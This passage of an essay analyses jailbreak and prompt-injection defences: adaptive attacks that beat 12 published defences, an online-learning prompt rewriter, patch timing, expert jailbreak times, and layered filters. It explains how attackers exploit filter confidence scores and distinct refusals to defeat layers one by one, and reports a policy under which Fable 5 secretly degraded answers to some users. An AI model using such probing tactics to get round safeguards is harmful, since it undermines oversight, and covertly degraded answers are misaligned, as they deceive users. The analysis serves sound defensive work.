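Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new tests used automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

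| Kind of defence | Number tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Stand-alone filters | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against one |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | Up to 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

The results differed sharply from those of static tests. Two of the defences that add instructions had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection, and one of the training methods had a published rate of 2%.

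The human participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat all 40 of their challenges. On a selected group of challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded 100% of the time. But the 100% is a collective success rate. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of solving a challenge, at least one would solve it 99% of the time. The collective rate is still relevant to a company with millions of users, which also faces a crowd, but it is weak evidence of what one determined person can do.

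The results for filters need care because Nasr and colleagues tested them on prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads for its user. A hidden instruction might tell the agent to delete a file, which is often an ordinary thing to do. Many of the successful instructions didn't look harmful, so the filters could have caught them only by raising many more false alarms. A request for help with a nerve agent, by contrast, is suspicious because of its subject. The study tested two other kinds of defence against jailbreaks, one that adds instructions and one that uses training, and both failed at least 96% of the time.

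The attackers also had advantages that most customers lack. After each try against a filter, the search program received the filter's verdict and confidence score. A falling score shows that a change brought the prompt closer to the threshold, which an attacker can't tell from a refusal alone. But this feedback wasn't essential, since the human participants succeeded with limited information.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed many tries because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, and didn't try to measure how hard it was. In one set of automated tests, the attacking program had 32 sessions of five tries for each goal, or 160 tries in total. If each try independently had a 2% chance of success, the program would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Under the invented rule, in which 20% of failures get an account closed, it would also use up about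 30 accounts. None of the tests included such a rule, so they measure the defences without the penalties that a company could add.

Three of the four filters were small classifiers built on BERT, an older language model. The study didn't test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which paid attackers have needed far longer to defeat.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters easy to deploy and useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, as one limited part of a broader defence. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum, tries it twice and gives up is a real threat, and a static test measures fairly well how often a filter stops such attackers.

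### A defence that changes between attempts

An attacker who adapts has an advantage over a defence that stays the same. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, therefore built a defence that changes during the attack.

Their system puts a small language model in front of the main one to rewrite every prompt. The rewriter first learns to turn jailbreak prompts back into the plain harmful requests behind them, much like the trained summariser that Zeng and colleagues used against persuasion. It then trains on harmful and harmless prompts, with a higher reward when the main model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones well.

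Online learning begins once the system is in use. Whenever the main model refuses a prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make a refusal more likely next time. An attacker who changes a few words and tries again then faces a rewriter that has already learned from a similar prompt. In the experiments, the rewriter was updated after every five prompts.

This creates a risk of learning too much from one attacker. Fifty versions of the same prompt would push the rewriter in the same direction 50 times and could spoil its handling of everything else. The researchers reduce this risk by splitting each update into two parts:

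*g*′ = λ × *g*(repeated) + *g*(new)

Here *g*(repeated) is the part of the new update that points in the same direction as recent updates, and *g*(new) is the part at right angles to it. The system multiplies *g*(repeated) by λ = 0.01, which nearly removes it. If recent updates all pointed along the first of two axes and the next one is (3, 4), the system applies (0.03, 4). It also mixes in old training examples so that the rewriter doesn't forget them.

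Kaneko and colleagues tested the defence on GPT-4o mini, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, each time excluding the attack method under test from the rewriter's earlier training. In one set of results, judged by Llama Guard, the AutoDAN attack succeeded 67% of the time without a defence, 40% with the rewriter alone and 23% with online learning, in which the defence keeps learning during the attack.

The researchers also report better answers to harmless prompts, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured a loss of quality. But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the rewriter's training data, so the improvement may be smaller on other requests.

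The rewriter learns only from the main model's refusals, so it misses the worst mistakes, which are the jailbreaks that work. It also learns to cause more wrongful refusals each time the main model refuses an honest question. A hostile user might provoke refusals on purpose to make the service worse for others. A company could have people check a sample of the refusals before the system learns from them, but this would slow the system's response, and a fast response is the method's main attraction.

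In the experiments, an attacker's prompts made up a large part of the traffic. On a busy service, they would be mixed with millions of unrelated messages and have much less influence on a shared rewriter. A separate rewriter for each account would respond more strongly, but an attacker could escape it by opening a new account.

### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Companies more often update a defence between attacks. They look for new jailbreaks, or pay others to report them, then retrain their classifiers to stop them. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one NVIDIA A100 chip, or about 80 years. The company planned to continue the search after release, and says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, develops a fix and tests again.

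Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. After concentrating on the surrounding system for GPT-5.6, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra.

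A repair is more useful the sooner it arrives. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a new jailbreak and the company needs two weeks to fix each one. An expert who starts again after every fix has a working jailbreak 98% of the time. If the company fixed each one within an hour, the figure would fall to about 13%. In June 2026, Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the US government restricted Fable 5. Anthropic suspended the model in the meantime, but few companies would take a product offline for every reported weakness.

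The company also has to learn that a jailbreak exists before it can begin a repair. Anthropic has since said that it is creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak being used to devastate a power grid, it promises to start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. But an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private won't report it, so the company has to find it through its own tests or by monitoring accounts.

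Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of code, but a classifier has no single line that makes it accept a bad request, and retraining it can change how it classifies many other prompts. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating for one that exploits a basic ability of the model and would take a long time to fix.

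### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures progress by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. They have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have tested.

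Part of that increase came about because the company behind the later system had dealt with familiar attacks, which is real progress. The experts beat the earlier system with a public attack they already knew, but had to develop a new one for the later system. Nobody needed a new attack on the earlier system, so the comparison can't show how long one would have taken.

The improvement is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in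 capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Results from 2026 don't suggest that the problem has gone away. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on all the harmful cyber requests in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The drop from the earlier seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards have weakened, because this test covered cyberattacks and companies usually defend most heavily against biological misuse.

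Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", and it can mislead in both directions. The institute's experts often have more help than a criminal would. In joint work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and versions of the model without some of its protections. They could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and the company switched off some of its enforcement during the tests. An outsider would lack this information and could lose an account after a few failures, and a novice would need much longer still.

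But only one person has to spend the seven hours. If that person publishes the jailbreak, other users can copy it in minutes until the company fixes the vulnerability. Attackers also improve. Davies says his team has responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If computers can find jailbreaks, hours of expert time will become a less useful measure than computing cost and the number of accounts an attack uses.

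### When a second layer helps

The usual answer to an imperfect defence is to add another. As with a self-check, the gain depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that get past the first, 5% get through. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

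These differences matter even more when the attacker keeps trying. The table applies the earlier formulas to the three cases.

| Attempts that get past both layers | Success within 100 tries | Success with one account, if 20% of failures close it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 63% | 5% |
| 5% (second layer misses half) | 99% | 21% |
| 10% (identical failures) | Over 99.9% | 36% |

Even two independent layers usually fail when an attacker can try 100 times without penalty. The best result in the table comes from combining independent layers with a penalty for failed attempts.

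Showing that the layers fail independently is hard, because a test on a fixed set of attacks doesn't reveal how they behave when an attacker adapts to them. Two filters may miss different prompts in an old collection, but an attacker will look for prompts that both miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. Filters that all check for harmful wording will tend to miss the same harmless-looking instruction.

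Layers that use different evidence have a better chance of stopping a persistent attacker. A classifier checks the content of a request, while account monitoring can detect that someone is sending several requests a second. Rewriting a prompt may get it past the classifier but doesn't change the request rate.

An attacker also gains if refusals show which layer blocked the prompt. Suppose there are two layers, and each independently lets through one variation in ten. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker needs about 100 tries on average to find a prompt that passes both. If the refusals differ, the attacker needs about ten tries to get past the first layer, and can then keep what worked and get past the second in about ten more. The total falls to about 20, provided that changes aimed at the second layer don't cause the first to block the prompt.

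Each new layer can also raise its own false alarms. Two layers that each flag 1% of harmless prompts will together flag almost 2% if their errors are independent, and 1% if they flag the same prompts. Ideally, the layers would miss different attacks but flag the same harmless prompts, though neither is guaranteed.

### Should users know when a safeguard acts?

If feedback helps attackers, a company might prefer to hide its safeguards. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with one of Fable 5's restrictions, which covered requests for help in developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Under the original policy, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but the system would secretly make the answers less useful, for example by changing the prompt. For biology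 and cybersecurity, Fable 5 instead handed requests to a weaker model and told the user.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company announced within days that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and developers who call the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal.

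*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation of its decision to hide a safeguard. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust to users probing it. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why.

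The technical argument has some support. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested depends on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Automated attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. Secrecy helped, but it was far from enough. Anthropic keeps its self-assessment flags silent for a similar reason.

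Yet a hidden restriction is unusually harmful when it is applied by mistake. Suppose a student working on a small language model triggers it by accident. The student gets poor advice that looks like Fable 5's best effort, and may spend days building on it. Without a visible block, the student doesn't know to complain or ask another model. If 0.03% of 10 million conversations a day triggered the restriction, 3,000 people a day would be in this position, not counting any who were really breaking the rules.

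A company doesn't hear about mistakes that its users can't see. Fable 5's visible biology safeguards drew loud complaints, and Anthropic later cut those interventions sharply. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting out conservative and working to improve. A claim of very few false positives is much harder to check when the people affected have no reason to report them.

The company can protect some information without deceiving anyone. It can tell users that a safeguard has acted and give a broad reason, without revealing the confidence score or which layer was triggered. An attacker still learns whether each attempt worked, but has less to guide the next one. The company can also record a suspicious conversation silently and leave the answer unchanged, so honest users get the same quality of reply. If the company later restricts the account because of that record, it can explain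 why and let the user appeal.
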